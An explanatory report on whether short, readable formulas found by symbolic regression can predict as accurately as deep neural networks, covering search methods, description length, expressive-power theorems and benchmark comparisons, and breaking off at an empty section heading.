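# Can short, readable formulas predict as well as deep neural networks, and why might they?

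## What is a closed-form model, and what counts as matching a deep network?

Predicting an outcome from data usually means fitting a function. Given a table of past cases, each with measured inputs and an outcome, the goal is to find a rule that turns a new case's inputs into a good guess at its outcome. For centuries scientists wrote such rules as short formulas, like Newton's law of gravitation and Snell's law of refraction. For many prediction problems the usual choice is now a deep neural network, a function with anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can understand by reading it. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy people lose by using a short formula instead, partly because "formula" and "as accurate as" can each mean several things.

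A closed-form model is a prediction rule written as one finite expression built from input variables, constants, arithmetic and standard functions such as exp, log and sin. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, use nearly the same definition and speak of "a relatively small number of basic functions". This limits which functions a model may use but not how often it may use them, so a neural network qualifies.

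### A network as a formula

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed S-shaped curve. The output is a weighted sum of the two units plus one more constant. In full, the network is

y = c + v₁ / (1 + exp(a₁x + b₁)) + v₂ / (1 + exp(a₂x + b₂))

Training chooses the seven constants c, v₁, a₁, b₁, v₂, a₂ and b₂. Everything else is addition, multiplication, division and exp. Many modern networks use a different unit, max(0, z), which also has a closed form, (z + √(z²))/2.

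Expression size is the number of operators, variables and constants in a formula, or equivalently the number of nodes when the formula is drawn as a tree. The two-unit network has size 23, counting ten symbols for each unit, the constant c, and the two plus signs that join the pieces. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 such units has 1,013,001 constants. A single expression can't store intermediate results, so it must repeat all 1,000 lower-layer units inside each upper-layer unit. This takes about 47 million symbols, or more than 15,000 pages at 3,000 symbols a page. Naming the intermediate results reduces the size to roughly four million.

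Both kinds of model are therefore formulas, and the open question is whether a short one can predict as well as a long one. A closed-form model is not necessarily readable. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, repeat Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with very many variables is no more interpretable than a compact network, and they report that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability. Size can at least be counted, so this report uses "compact model" to mean one short enough to read.

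### How a program finds a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. This problem is NP-hard (Aldeia, 2025, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*), so no known method can guarantee finding the best formula in reasonable time. Most programs therefore search by trial and error. The most common approach is genetic programming, which imitates natural selection on a population of formulas. John Koza popularised it in 1992.

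A small invented dataset shows the steps. A ball rolls from rest down a long ramp, and someone notes how far it has gone after each of the first eight seconds: 7, 21, 44, 78, 124, 181, 243 and 322 centimetres. (The distances are 5t², where t is the time in seconds, plus errors of one or two centimetres. The program does not have this information.)

The program stores each candidate formula as an expression tree, with variables or constants at the leaves and operators at the inner nodes, and computes a prediction from the leaves up to the root. It begins with a population of random trees, one of which might be c·t. To judge that tree, it needs a value for c. Early genetic programming drew constants at random and left evolution to improve them. This was slow because a correct form with a bad constant looks like a bad formula. Modern programs usually fit each tree's constants directly, by least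 squares or by an iterative method such as Levenberg–Marquardt. For c·t the best value of c is 31.7, which gives a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 41.5 centimetres.

Next the program picks parent trees, often by drawing a few at random and keeping the best, and makes new trees from them. Mutation changes part of one tree. For example, replacing the leaf t in c·t with t·t gives c·t·t, which fits to within 1.6 centimetres. Recombination cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it to another. Over a few generations, it can join c·t·t to a straight line to produce a formula with three constants. The program then selects which trees to keep and starts the next round.

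| Formula after fitting | Size | Root mean squared error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 127.5 | 1 | 105.7 |
| 31.7·t | 3 | 41.5 |
| 44.9·t − 74.6 | 5 | 24.1 |
| 5.00·t·t | 5 | 1.6 |
| 5.25·t·t − 2.35·t + 4.18 | 11 | 1.1 |

The straight line 44.9·t − 74.6 is excluded because 5.00·t·t has the same size and a much smaller error. The other four formulas make up the Pareto front, meaning that no other formula matches or beats them on both accuracy and size. A formula's size depends a little on how it is written. The last one shrinks from 11 nodes to 9 when rewritten as t·(5.25·t − 2.35) + 4.18. Aldeia devotes a chapter to simplifying equivalent formulas, which otherwise clutter the search.

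Someone still has to choose one formula from the front, usually the one at the "elbow", where a further cut in size sharply reduces accuracy. Here that is 5.00·t·t. The formula of size 3 has 26 times its error, while the formula of size 11 reduces the error by only a third.

### Description length

The elbow is a rule of thumb that can fail badly. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, at three sample sizes and four noise levels, and ran PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, with its default settings. PySR chose a complicated formula every time, even though the inputs had no bearing on the outcome. It could not choose the constant because the simplest formula sits at the end of the Pareto front and so can never be an elbow. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo were comparing PySR with their own program, which found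 the constant in every case, and they tested only default settings on toy problems. The result is stronger evidence against the elbow rule than against PySR's search.

Their alternative puts size and error into one currency. The description length of a model is the number of nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) that it takes to state the model and then the data given the model. Shorter is better. In practice researchers approximate it as half the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) minus the log prior of the formula:

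description length = BIC/2 − ln p(m)

BIC/2 = (N/2)·[ln(2πs²) + 1] + ((k + 1)/2)·ln N

Here N is the number of data points, s² is the mean squared error after fitting, and k is the number of fitted constants. The extra 1 counts the noise level, which is also estimated. The prior p(m) is the probability of formula m before seeing the data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo derive the ln N penalty for constants from probability theory. The penalty arises because a formula is scored on how well it fits across all the values its constants might take, and a formula with many constants fits badly for most of them.

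On the ball data, where N is 8, the three-constant formula fits better than 5.00·t·t, which lowers its score by 3.1 nats, but its extra constants add 2.1. Half the BIC is 17.1 nats for 5.00·t·t and 16.0 for the longer formula, so the longer one is slightly ahead on this part of the score. The prior reverses the order. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator adds 2 nats. The prior then adds 4 nats to 5.00·t·t, which has two operators, and 10 to the longer formula, which has five. The totals are 21.1 and 26.0, and the gap of 4.9 nats corresponds to odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of the short formula.

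With only eight points, the prior outweighs the difference in fit. If there had been eighty points with the same proportional gain in fit, the longer formula would have come out 21 nats ahead, because the fit term grows with N while the prior stays fixed.

### The Bayesian machine scientist

The Bayesian machine scientist, which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare with PySR, uses this score throughout its search. For its prior, described in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020), Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and counted how often each operator occurs. They then chose the prior that assumes the least beyond those counts and their spread. Up to a constant, −ln p(m) for a formula m is the sum over operators of αn + βn², where n is the number of times the operator appears in the formula and the corpus fixes α and β for each operator. Adding a rare function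 therefore lowers a formula's prior probability more than adding a common one. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that the choice of prior is in a sense arbitrary, but argue that it is explicit, so anyone can inspect or replace it. They also argue that leaving the prior out would not be neutral. There are exponentially more long formulas than short ones, so treating all formulas as equally likely favours the long ones.

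At each step of the search, the program proposes a change to the current expression tree. It can swap an operator or variable, which might turn θ·x₁ into θ + x₁, add a term, giving θ·x₁ + x₂, or replace a whole block, giving θ·exp(x₂). It then applies the Metropolis rule, a standard method from statistical physics. If the new formula has a shorter description length, the program moves to it. If the new one is longer by Δ nats, the program moves with probability e^(−Δ), with a correction where some changes are proposed more often than their reverses. On the ball data, it would accept a step from 5.00·t·t to the three-constant formula about once in 140 proposals. Accepting some longer formulas lets the program leave a formula that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

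After a long enough run, the program has visited each formula in proportion to its probability given the data. A user can take the formula with the shortest description length, or average the predictions of many formulas from the run. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend the average for prediction, but an average over hundreds of formulas is itself a long formula, not the short, readable kind this report asks about.

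### Conditions of a fair comparison

A formula matches a network when their test errors on the same held-out data are indistinguishable. Both must be trained on the same rows and start from the same inputs. If only the formula receives an informative ratio of two variables that an expert worked out, the comparison measures the expert's contribution rather than the difference between the models.

The formula has to be compared with a strong network. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, for instance, compared the Bayesian machine scientist with a network of four hidden layers of ten units, which has 371 constants with their two inputs. They trained it three times on each dataset and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. This is sensible, but they used the same architecture for 25 training points as for 400 and did not search for a better one. A fair test would tune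 the network to each dataset and use a current design. For tabular data (rows and named columns), that can now mean a tabular foundation model, a network pre-trained on many synthetic tables that predicts on a new table without retraining.

In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) show the care involved, although their benchmark compares symbolic regression programs with one another. They train on 75 percent of each dataset and test on the remaining 25 percent. For most programs, they choose settings by cross-validation within the training data, fitting on two thirds and checking on the other third, in rotation. They repeat everything 30 times with different random seeds, because a search that depends on chance can do well once by luck.

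Their error measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. R² allows comparison across datasets with different units, but it can make a poor fit look good. On the ball data, the straight line scores 0.95, yet its typical error is fifteen times that of 5.00·t·t. A study should therefore state which measure it uses and, where possible, compare its error with the irreducible error, the part due to noise that no model can remove.

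The size of the test set matters just as much. With 100 test points and normally distributed errors, a measured mean squared error is uncertain by about 14 percent. Testing both models on the same rows cancels some of that uncertainty, but two models can still easily appear tied on a small test set. One dataset in the benchmark of Aldeia and colleagues has only six rows of Kepler's planetary data, so a test set made from a quarter of them would contain one or two planets.

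Finally, a comparison needs tests both inside and outside the range of the training data. Between one and eight seconds, the two leading formulas for the ball differ by about a centimetre. At twenty seconds, 5.00·t·t is still right to within a centimetre, but the three-constant formula is off by 57 centimetres. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues drew their test points the same way as their training points, so they tested only interpolation, not extrapolation (prediction outside the training range). A model can pass either test and fail the other.

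### The old belief in a trade-off

Much of the interest in the question comes from a belief that simple models must be less accurate. The best-known statement of this belief is by the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict when the aim is prediction and called this the "Occam dilemma" (Breiman, 2001). He graded two of his own tools to illustrate it. A single decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, earned an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which takes a vote among 50 or 100 trees, earned an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent on a diabetes dataset. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

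In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared online in 2018 and in a journal in 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off (Rudin, 2018). She criticizes some of the evidence for this view, including a widely copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency. The chart shows accuracy rising as models become harder to explain, but it has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a deep network from 2018 with CART, the 1984 decision-tree method that produced Breiman's single trees.

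One of her own cases is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset and the larger gains came from reading the models and repairing the data. She also reports that a list of three rules, based on little more than age and past offences, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and that American courts use. She limits her claim to structured data whose columns are already meaningful, and grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Most of her examples are rule lists and point scores rather than formulas with exp or sin, so they support the case for compact closed-form models only by analogy.

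According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of Rudin's keynote that April, she said the belief lasted because researchers had confused the limits of their algorithms with the limits of the models. Older methods built trees greedily, one question at a time, and did not come near the best small tree. Researchers could make the same mistake with symbolic regression. When a program's best short formula predicts less accurately than a network, either no formula of that length is good enough or the search missed it, and the test error alone doesn't show which.

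## Can a short formula express everything a deep network can?

Whether any short formula is good enough depends partly on expressive power, which is the range of functions that formulas of a given size can compute. A function is included if some choice of constants produces it, even if those constants are hard to find.

Networks have a well-known guarantee of this kind, the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved in 1989, as *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) recounts, that networks can approximate every continuous function as closely as anyone likes. Take any continuous function f whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε. Then there are a number of units n and constants v, w and b such that

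f(x) − ε < v₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ·σ(wₙ·x + bₙ) < f(x) + ε for every x

where σ is an S-shaped curve like the one in the two-unit network. With several inputs, w·x stands for a weighted sum of them.

The sum in the middle is a closed-form model, so the theorem applies to formulas as well as networks. Karl Weierstrass proved a similar guarantee for polynomials in 1885. The theorem sets no limit on n, which may have to be enormous. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), such results give no insight into how large a network must be to reach a given accuracy. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable constants exist, and a training algorithm that sees a limited number of examples may never find them.

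### How networks save space by reusing results

A single expression has to copy intermediate results, and these copies build up quickly when a calculation has many steps. One example is applying the rule z → 4z(1 − z) k times, starting from a number x between 0 and 1.

Applying the rule x → 4x(1 − x) once gives a formula in which x appears twice. Applying it twice gives 4·4x(1 − x)·(1 − 4x(1 − x)), in which x appears four times. Each further step doubles the count, so after ten steps x appears 1,024 times and the formula has 6,139 symbols, or about two pages. A network with ten small layers, each applying the rule once to the previous layer's result, needs about 70 symbols. For thirty steps, the formula has 6.4 billion symbols and the network has 210.

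However it is arranged, a formula for the ten-step function needs at least 1,024 copies of x if it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Multiplied out, the function is a polynomial of degree 1,024, meaning that its highest power is x¹⁰²⁴. A single x has degree 1, and combining two expressions with one of these operations gives a degree no greater than the sum of theirs, so a formula's degree can't exceed the number of times x appears in it.

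Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a theorem about this kind of saving in ordinary networks. The building block is the tent function, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two max(0, z) units compute it as 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½). Ten layers of two units apply it ten times, producing a sawtooth with 512 teeth and 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single layer of n such units draws a line with at most n bends, so it needs 1,023 units to draw the same sawtooth.

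More generally, for every whole number k, a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can exactly compute some function that every network with at most k layers and 2^k units misses by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network needs more than a million to come closer than that. The theorem guarantees a saving in units only from k = 13, where 2^k first exceeds 3k³ + 12. By the same argument, boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees and a common choice for tabular data, need more than 2^(k³) nodes in total.

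Telgarsky's proof counts how often a graph crosses the height ½. Adding units to a layer adds crossings, while adding layers multiplies them. The graph of a network with m units in l layers has at most 2·(2m/l)^l stretches above or below that height, a limit that grows exponentially with the number of layers if their width stays the same. A model with too few stretches can't follow a sawtooth. If the model has 100 stretches and the sawtooth has 1,025, the model is on the wrong side throughout at least 40 percent of the sawtooth's stretches, so at best it does little better than a coin toss.

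Telgarsky's theorem matters less for prediction than it might seem, because it supplies one function for each k, and that function swings up and down exponentially many times. Results for gentler functions are weaker. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) that adding a third layer to a two-layer network can save exponentially many units on functions of many inputs whose steepness stays moderate. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) describes a barrier to proving such results for deeper networks. A proof that six-layer networks of moderate size cannot approximate some well-behaved function would also establish limits on Boolean circuits that the usual techniques probably cannot prove.

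According to *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), standard algorithms cannot learn Telgarsky's function even with a network deep enough to represent it. So the clearest proven advantage of depth is for a function that a trained network would not predict well either.

### The same function in seven symbols

The ten-step formula takes two pages only because of the operations it may use. Any number x between 0 and 1 equals sin²θ for the angle θ = arcsin √x. Putting sin²θ into the rule gives

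4·sin²θ·(1 − sin²θ) = 4·sin²θ·cos²θ = (2·sinθ·cosθ)² = sin²(2θ)

One step of the rule doubles the angle, so k steps multiply it by 2^k. The function after k steps is

sin²(2^k · arcsin √x)

For ten steps, the formula is sin²(1,024 arcsin √x). It has seven symbols (the square, sin, the multiplication sign, the constant, arcsin, the root and x), the same number as 4x(1 − x). Squaring alone also shortens the formula a great deal. Since 4z(1 − z) = 1 − (2z − 1)², a formula that can square a value in one operation needs only one copy of z at each step instead of two.

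| Operations allowed | Size after 10 steps | Size after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic operations, written out in full | 6,139 | 6.4 billion |
| Arithmetic and squaring | 71 | 211 |
| Arithmetic, squaring, root, sin and arcsin | 7 | 7 |

Telgarsky's sawtooth also has a short formula. According to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the function in the theorem is essentially the tent function applied k³ + 4 times. Applying the tent function j times gives (2/π)·arcsin(abs(sin(2^(j−1)·πx))), which fits on one line for any j. The theorem still holds because it covers only shallow networks whose units are made of polynomial pieces, and sine is not such a unit because it oscillates without limit.

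Such shortcuts are rare. This one exists because 4z(1 − z) is a form of the double-angle rule. With 3.9 in place of 4, nobody knows a comparable formula, although the squaring trick still works. When a layer holds several values and each one feeds several units in the next layer, neither the shortcut nor the squaring trick works in general.

Whether a function is compact depends on the list of permitted operations, which the user of a symbolic regression program usually chooses. With a longer list, each symbol in a formula takes more bits to state. It takes 4 bits when there are 16 symbols to choose from, and 5 when there are 32.

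### A calculator with one operator

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, went in the opposite direction and cut the list to the constant 1 and one operator:

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

The exponential is eml(x, 1), because ln 1 = 0. The logarithm uses the operator three times, as eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). The innermost application gives e − ln x, the next gives e^e/x, and the outermost gives e − (e − ln x), which is ln x. A computer search by Odrzywołek, a physicist, rebuilt all 36 entries on a list of scientific-calculator constants, variables, functions and operations, including π, sine and arcsine. Some of the intermediate steps need complex numbers. Stachowiak (2026), in *Algebraic structure behind Odrzywołek's EML operator*, explains the result through a simple link between exp, ln and subtraction, and finds that many other operators would also work.

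Whether "all" in the title is accurate depends on how "elementary function" is defined. Odrzywołek means finite expressions built from the 36 entries, while the classical definition also admits the roots of polynomial equations. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) cites a rebuttal titled *Not all elementary functions can be expressed with exp-minus-log*.

The single operator eml doesn't let formulas express anything new, since every eml expression is an ordinary formula in exp, ln and subtraction. It also makes most formulas longer. The product x·y has three symbols in ordinary notation, while the shortest eml version that Odrzywołek found has 17. An eml expression is still a tree, so, like any other formula, it has to write out an intermediate result again each time it uses it.

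Building every formula from a single operation may make the right formula easier to search for. Every formula becomes a tree of identical nodes, and gradient descent, the method that trains networks, can adjust what goes into each node. Odrzywołek tried this in more than 1,000 runs. From random starting points, training recovered the right formula every time with trees two levels deep, in about a quarter of runs at three or four levels, and in under 1 percent at five. It failed in all 448 attempts at six levels, and plain multiplication needs a tree eight levels deep. When Odrzywołek instead started from the correct tree and added random noise to its weights, training returned to the right formula every time, even at five and six levels, so the difficulty is in getting near the right formula.

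### Any dataset from a single constant

The identity sin²(2^k · arcsin √x) has a stranger use. Turn the starting value into a constant α that someone can choose, and turn the number of steps into the input. Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published a formula of this kind in 2018 and fitted it to a scatterplot in the shape of an elephant. According to Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018), it can fit any set of points as long as the user picks the constant with extreme precision. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains step by step how to find that constant. The formula, at Boué's default precision, is

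f(j) = sin²(2^(8j) · arcsin √α), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

For any list of numbers between 0 and 1, some value of α makes f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on reproduce the list to within 0.025.

Suppose the data are 0.27, 0.81 and 0.45. Their digits, written one after another, form the single constant 0.278145. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole part gives 0.8145, which begins with the second value. Doing this again gives 0.45. Boué does the same in binary, with eight bits per value. Multiplying by 2⁸ moves the digits eight places to the left, and because the sine repeats, it discards the whole part. Boué first converts each value into an angle, so that sin² converts it back.

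With suitable constants, Boué's formula reproduced drawings of animals, the sound of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each. The constant for 50 values needs 50 × 8 = 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, which is as many bits as a plain list of the values at the same precision. Boué then fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an American share index, with a constant of about 230 digits. From day 96 onwards, the formula's predictions jump randomly within the range of the earlier prices.

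Expression size doesn't reflect any of this, because it counts a constant as one symbol however many digits it has. The BIC doesn't either, since its penalty for one constant is about 2 nats for 50 points, while Boué's constant holds 400 bits, or 277 nats. The BIC is a good approximation when the first few digits of a constant are enough, because small changes barely affect the fit. In Boué's formula, the hundredth digit matters as much as the first, but for a different data point. A full description length includes every digit, and by that measure the formula is no shorter than the list of data. Boué also suggests using description length instead of counting parameters.

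### Fixed-size formulas for every continuous function

Boué's formula reproduces the data only at whole-number inputs. Michael Boshernitzan had already found formulas that work for all inputs in 1986. *Universal functions and exactly solvable chaotic systems* (2008) gives one of them:

y(t) = c + ∫ from 0 to t + a of [b·d / (1 + d² − cos(b·s))] · cos(e^s) ds

The formula has four adjustable constants, a, b, c and d. With the right choice of constants, it can approximate any continuous function on any bounded interval as closely as desired. It is not a closed-form model because it contains an integral.

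Laczkovich and Ruzsa (2000), in *Elementary and Integral-Elementary Functions*, proved that formulas without integrals can approximate every continuous function along the whole number line. The formulas use only sin, exp, log, arcsin and arithmetic, nested at most 19 levels deep. A formula nested that deeply has at most about a million symbols, however complicated the function it approximates. Their work began with a question about the number of primes up to x, and they proved that some formula gives this number exactly for every whole number x. Nobody can use that formula to find primes, because its constants encode the answer and can't be worked out without already knowing the primes.

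*Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) proves the equivalent result for networks. For any given number of inputs, there is a fixed-size network with sin and arcsin units that can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy when only its weights are adjusted. The network uses arcsin(sin x), a zigzag, to cut the input range into small intervals and give each one a number n. It then needs two constants, s and w, for which s·sin(w·n), wrapped round a circle, is close to the right value for every interval at once. Such constants always exist, but Yarotsky concedes that the complexity is hidden in the weights, and that computing s is infeasible even for a fairly small number of intervals.

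Researchers have since made these constructions more practical. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2022 network that is 11 layers deep and 36d(2d + 1) units wide for d inputs, and a 2025 variant that people can train. The 2022 network is 108 units wide even for one input, so a formula of fixed size can still be much too long to read.

All of these formulas rely on a function that oscillates forever. Yarotsky also proved that S-shaped units, max(0, z) units and most others in common use cannot do the same. A formula of fixed size that uses only arithmetic, exp and log can cross zero only a limited number of times, whatever its constants, so it cannot follow a target that crosses more often. Leaving sine and cosine off the list of permitted operations therefore closes this loophole, but it makes formulas for periodic targets much longer.

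### Most functions have no short formula

If each digit of a constant counts as a symbol, short formulas can express only a limited number of functions. There are 2^b strings of b bits, so b bits can specify at most 2^b functions. A formula of 20 symbols from a list of 16 takes 80 bits, so such formulas can express at most 2^80 functions.

There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes, and the 80-bit formulas can reproduce at most 2^80 of them. Allowing 100 mistakes still leaves almost all labellings out of reach. Each formula is within 100 mistakes of at most 2^469 labellings, so together the formulas reach 90 percent accuracy on at most 2^549, or one in 2^451. A network with a single layer of 1,000 units can reproduce all 2^1000 labellings exactly.

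The same counting argument applies to a network, with a larger b. Telgarsky proved that when randomly labelled cases sufficiently outnumber a network's constants, even the best choice of constants almost always gets at least a quarter of the cases wrong.

Random labels, however, have no pattern to learn. A network trained on half of the 1,000 cases will do no better than chance on the other half, and neither will a short formula. A gap appears only when the function is regular enough for a network to learn from examples but too intricate for 80 bits. The height of the land is such a function. Given enough survey points, a network can fill in the heights between them, because neighbouring places tend to have similar heights, but no short formula in latitude and longitude can reproduce every hill in a country. For the ball on the ramp, by contrast, 5t² leaves out only the measurement errors.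 Theory thus rules out neither a match nor a gap, and the answer depends on whether the things people want to predict are simple like the ball's motion or intricate like the height of the land.

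## When the data really come from a formula, does finding it beat a network?

Short formulas have their best chance against a network when the data come from a formula. To test this case, researchers choose a formula, compute its value at random inputs, add noise of a known size, and fit both a formula and a network to the results. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues did this with two formulas of two inputs each. They drew both at random from the prior of the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that searches for the formula with the shortest description length.

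Each training set had 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 points, with both inputs between −2 and 2 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The program searched for formulas to fit each set, and the researchers kept the one with the shortest description length among those it visited. The network, which has 371 constants, was trained on the same points. Both models predicted a new test set made in the same way. The irreducible error is s, because the test outcomes contain noise of the same size.

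### Three levels of noise

At low noise, the program recovers the true formula and its error equals the noise level s, so halving the noise halves the error. The network's error also falls with the noise, but only down to a certain noise level. The network fits a surface that passes near the training points and has to estimate the height between them. With 100 points on a square of side 4, each point covers an area of about 0.4 by 0.4, and more precise measurements don't narrow those gaps. Random forests did worse than the network.

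At high noise, the formula and the network predict equally well, because the noise is much larger than any difference between them. Suppose the true formula's values have a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation s of 5. A model that always predicts the average has an error of √(25 + 1) = 5.10, only 2 percent above the irreducible error. With this much noise, the shortest description of the data is a constant or a single variable rather than the true formula. A formula that ties with a network on very noisy data may therefore be unrelated to how the data arose.

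Between these extremes, the program finds the true formula in some datasets and misses it in others, and its error rises above s. For one of the two formulas, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues made 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula had the shortest description length in every dataset when the noise was below about 0.6, and in almost none when it was above 2. Constants and other trivial formulas were rare in the search at noise below 2 but made up most of it above 3. The change is abrupt, and the researchers compare it to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

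The set-up favours the program, because the formulas came from the prior it uses to score candidates. The researchers also tried a third formula from outside the prior. A tuned network would probably have levelled off at a lower error, but it would still have had to estimate values between the points.

### Deriving the transition

The noise level at which the true formula disappears follows from the description length. Compare the true formula with the simplest rival, a constant. The formula's mean squared error is s². The constant's is s² + V, where V is the variance of the true function over the range of the inputs. Let k be the number of constants in the true formula, and let D be the number of extra nats that it takes to state the true formula instead of the trivial one. Subtracting one description length from the other gives

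constant − true formula = (N/2)·ln(1 + V/s²) − D − ((k − 1)/2)·ln N

The first term is what the constant loses by fitting badly, and the other two are what it saves by being simple. The true formula wins while the total is positive. Setting the total to zero and solving for s gives the transition noise:

s = √(V / (e^x − 1)), where x = (2D + (k − 1)·ln N) / N

When N is large, x is small and e^x − 1 is close to x, which leaves

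s ≈ √(V·N / (2D + (k − 1)·ln N))

For V = 1, k = 3, D = 10 (five operators at 2 nats each) and 100 points, the approximation gives √(100/29.2) ≈ 1.85.

| Points | Transition noise, approximate | Transition noise, exact | Error of a constant at that noise, above the irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 100 | 1.85 | 1.72 | 16% |
| 400 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5.44 | 5.39 | 2% |

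The true formula can win when noise makes up three quarters of the variation in the outcome if there are 100 points, and 97 percent if there are 1,000. Four times as much data roughly doubles the noise the formula can tolerate, so with enough data it can win at any noise level. The last column shows why the middle regime does the most harm in small datasets. Failing to find the formula makes predictions much worse with 25 points but hardly affects them with 1,000.

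The formula for s gives an upper bound on the noise at which the true formula still wins, because it considers only one rival, the constant. A formula of intermediate complexity can beat the true formula at a lower noise level. A likely rival is the true formula without its smallest term. Suppose that term contributes a variance of 0.01 and adds 4 nats to the description length. By the same calculation, with 100 points and the same number of constants in both formulas, the shorter formula wins once the noise passes 0.35, while the constant wins only above 1.72.

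Guimerà and Sales-Pardo find that, at low noise, all the formulas with nearly the shortest description length resemble the true one. Close to the transition, they find a varied Rashomon set (a collection of models that do almost as well as the best), whose members describe the same data in incompatible ways. They also argue that, above the transition, no algorithm can identify the true formula from the data alone. A scientist may have other information, such as the units of the variables or a theory that links them.

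### Beyond the range of the training data

In all of these tests, the test points came from the same square as the training points. A true formula should have a larger advantage outside that square, because it holds everywhere. Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert built a network on this idea in *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016). The network's units compute sines, cosines and products instead of one fixed curve, and training pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a short formula. On data from known formulas, it often made accurate predictions outside the training range.

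Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *TabularMath*. They had GPT-5 turn each of 100 school word problems and 14 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, into a program with variable inputs. One of their illustrations is the price of an item after a discount and tax, p·(1 − d)·(1 + t). They then ran each program on 2,048 sets of inputs to produce a table without noise.

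In the main test, the researchers sampled 128 rows, trained on the 102 with the lowest answers and tested on the 26 with the highest. For the word problems, 96 percent of the test answers were larger than every training answer. Most test rows had all their inputs within the training range, so the test required extrapolation in the answers more than in the inputs. A prediction counted as exact if it rounded to the right whole number.

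| Method | Exact answers, random test rows | Exact answers, out of range | Median R², out of range | Problems with every out-of-range answer exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 | 72 of 100 |
| Polynomial with reciprocals of the inputs | 49.3% | 46.4% | 0.98 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a language model | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 | 32 |
| TabPFN v2.5, a tabular foundation model | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 | 2 |
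| XGBoost, boosted decision trees | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 | 0 |

TabPFN has an R² of 0.76 but gets only 7.8 percent of answers exactly right. Within the training range, too, a median R² of 0.999 goes with only 39.5 percent exact answers. R² measures errors relative to the spread of the answers, while a prediction rounds to the exact answer only if its error is below half a unit, whatever the spread. If the answers have a standard deviation of 50 and every prediction is exactly 1 too high, R² is 1 − 1/2,500, or 0.9996, but no answer is exact. With the same spread, an R² of 0.99 allows a typical error of 5 units, a tenth of the standard deviation.

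Counting exact answers is a harsh test for TabPFN, which was designed to smooth over noisy data, but PySR also leads on R². More data didn't close the gap. Going from 128 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN's share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points within the training range and by 0.4 points outside it. Boosted trees fail because they average training answers, so they cannot predict anything above the largest of them.

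The comparison was somewhat uneven. PySR received only the original inputs, while TabPFN and the other tabular methods also received derived columns, such as logarithms and remainders, for a total of 25 to 98 columns. TabPFN ran with default settings. PySR had two minutes per problem and a list of operations (the four arithmetic ones, rounding down and absolute value) that suits word problems well. These choices could explain part of the 68-point gap, but probably not all of it.

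Not all neural networks fail at the task. GPT-OSS-120B read the training rows as text and answered 39 percent of the out-of-range questions exactly. It got every answer right in 32 problems and none right in 49, which suggests that it sometimes worked out the rule, though Cheng and colleagues measured only its answers. It is an open-weight model from 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

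### Problems that defeated the formulas too

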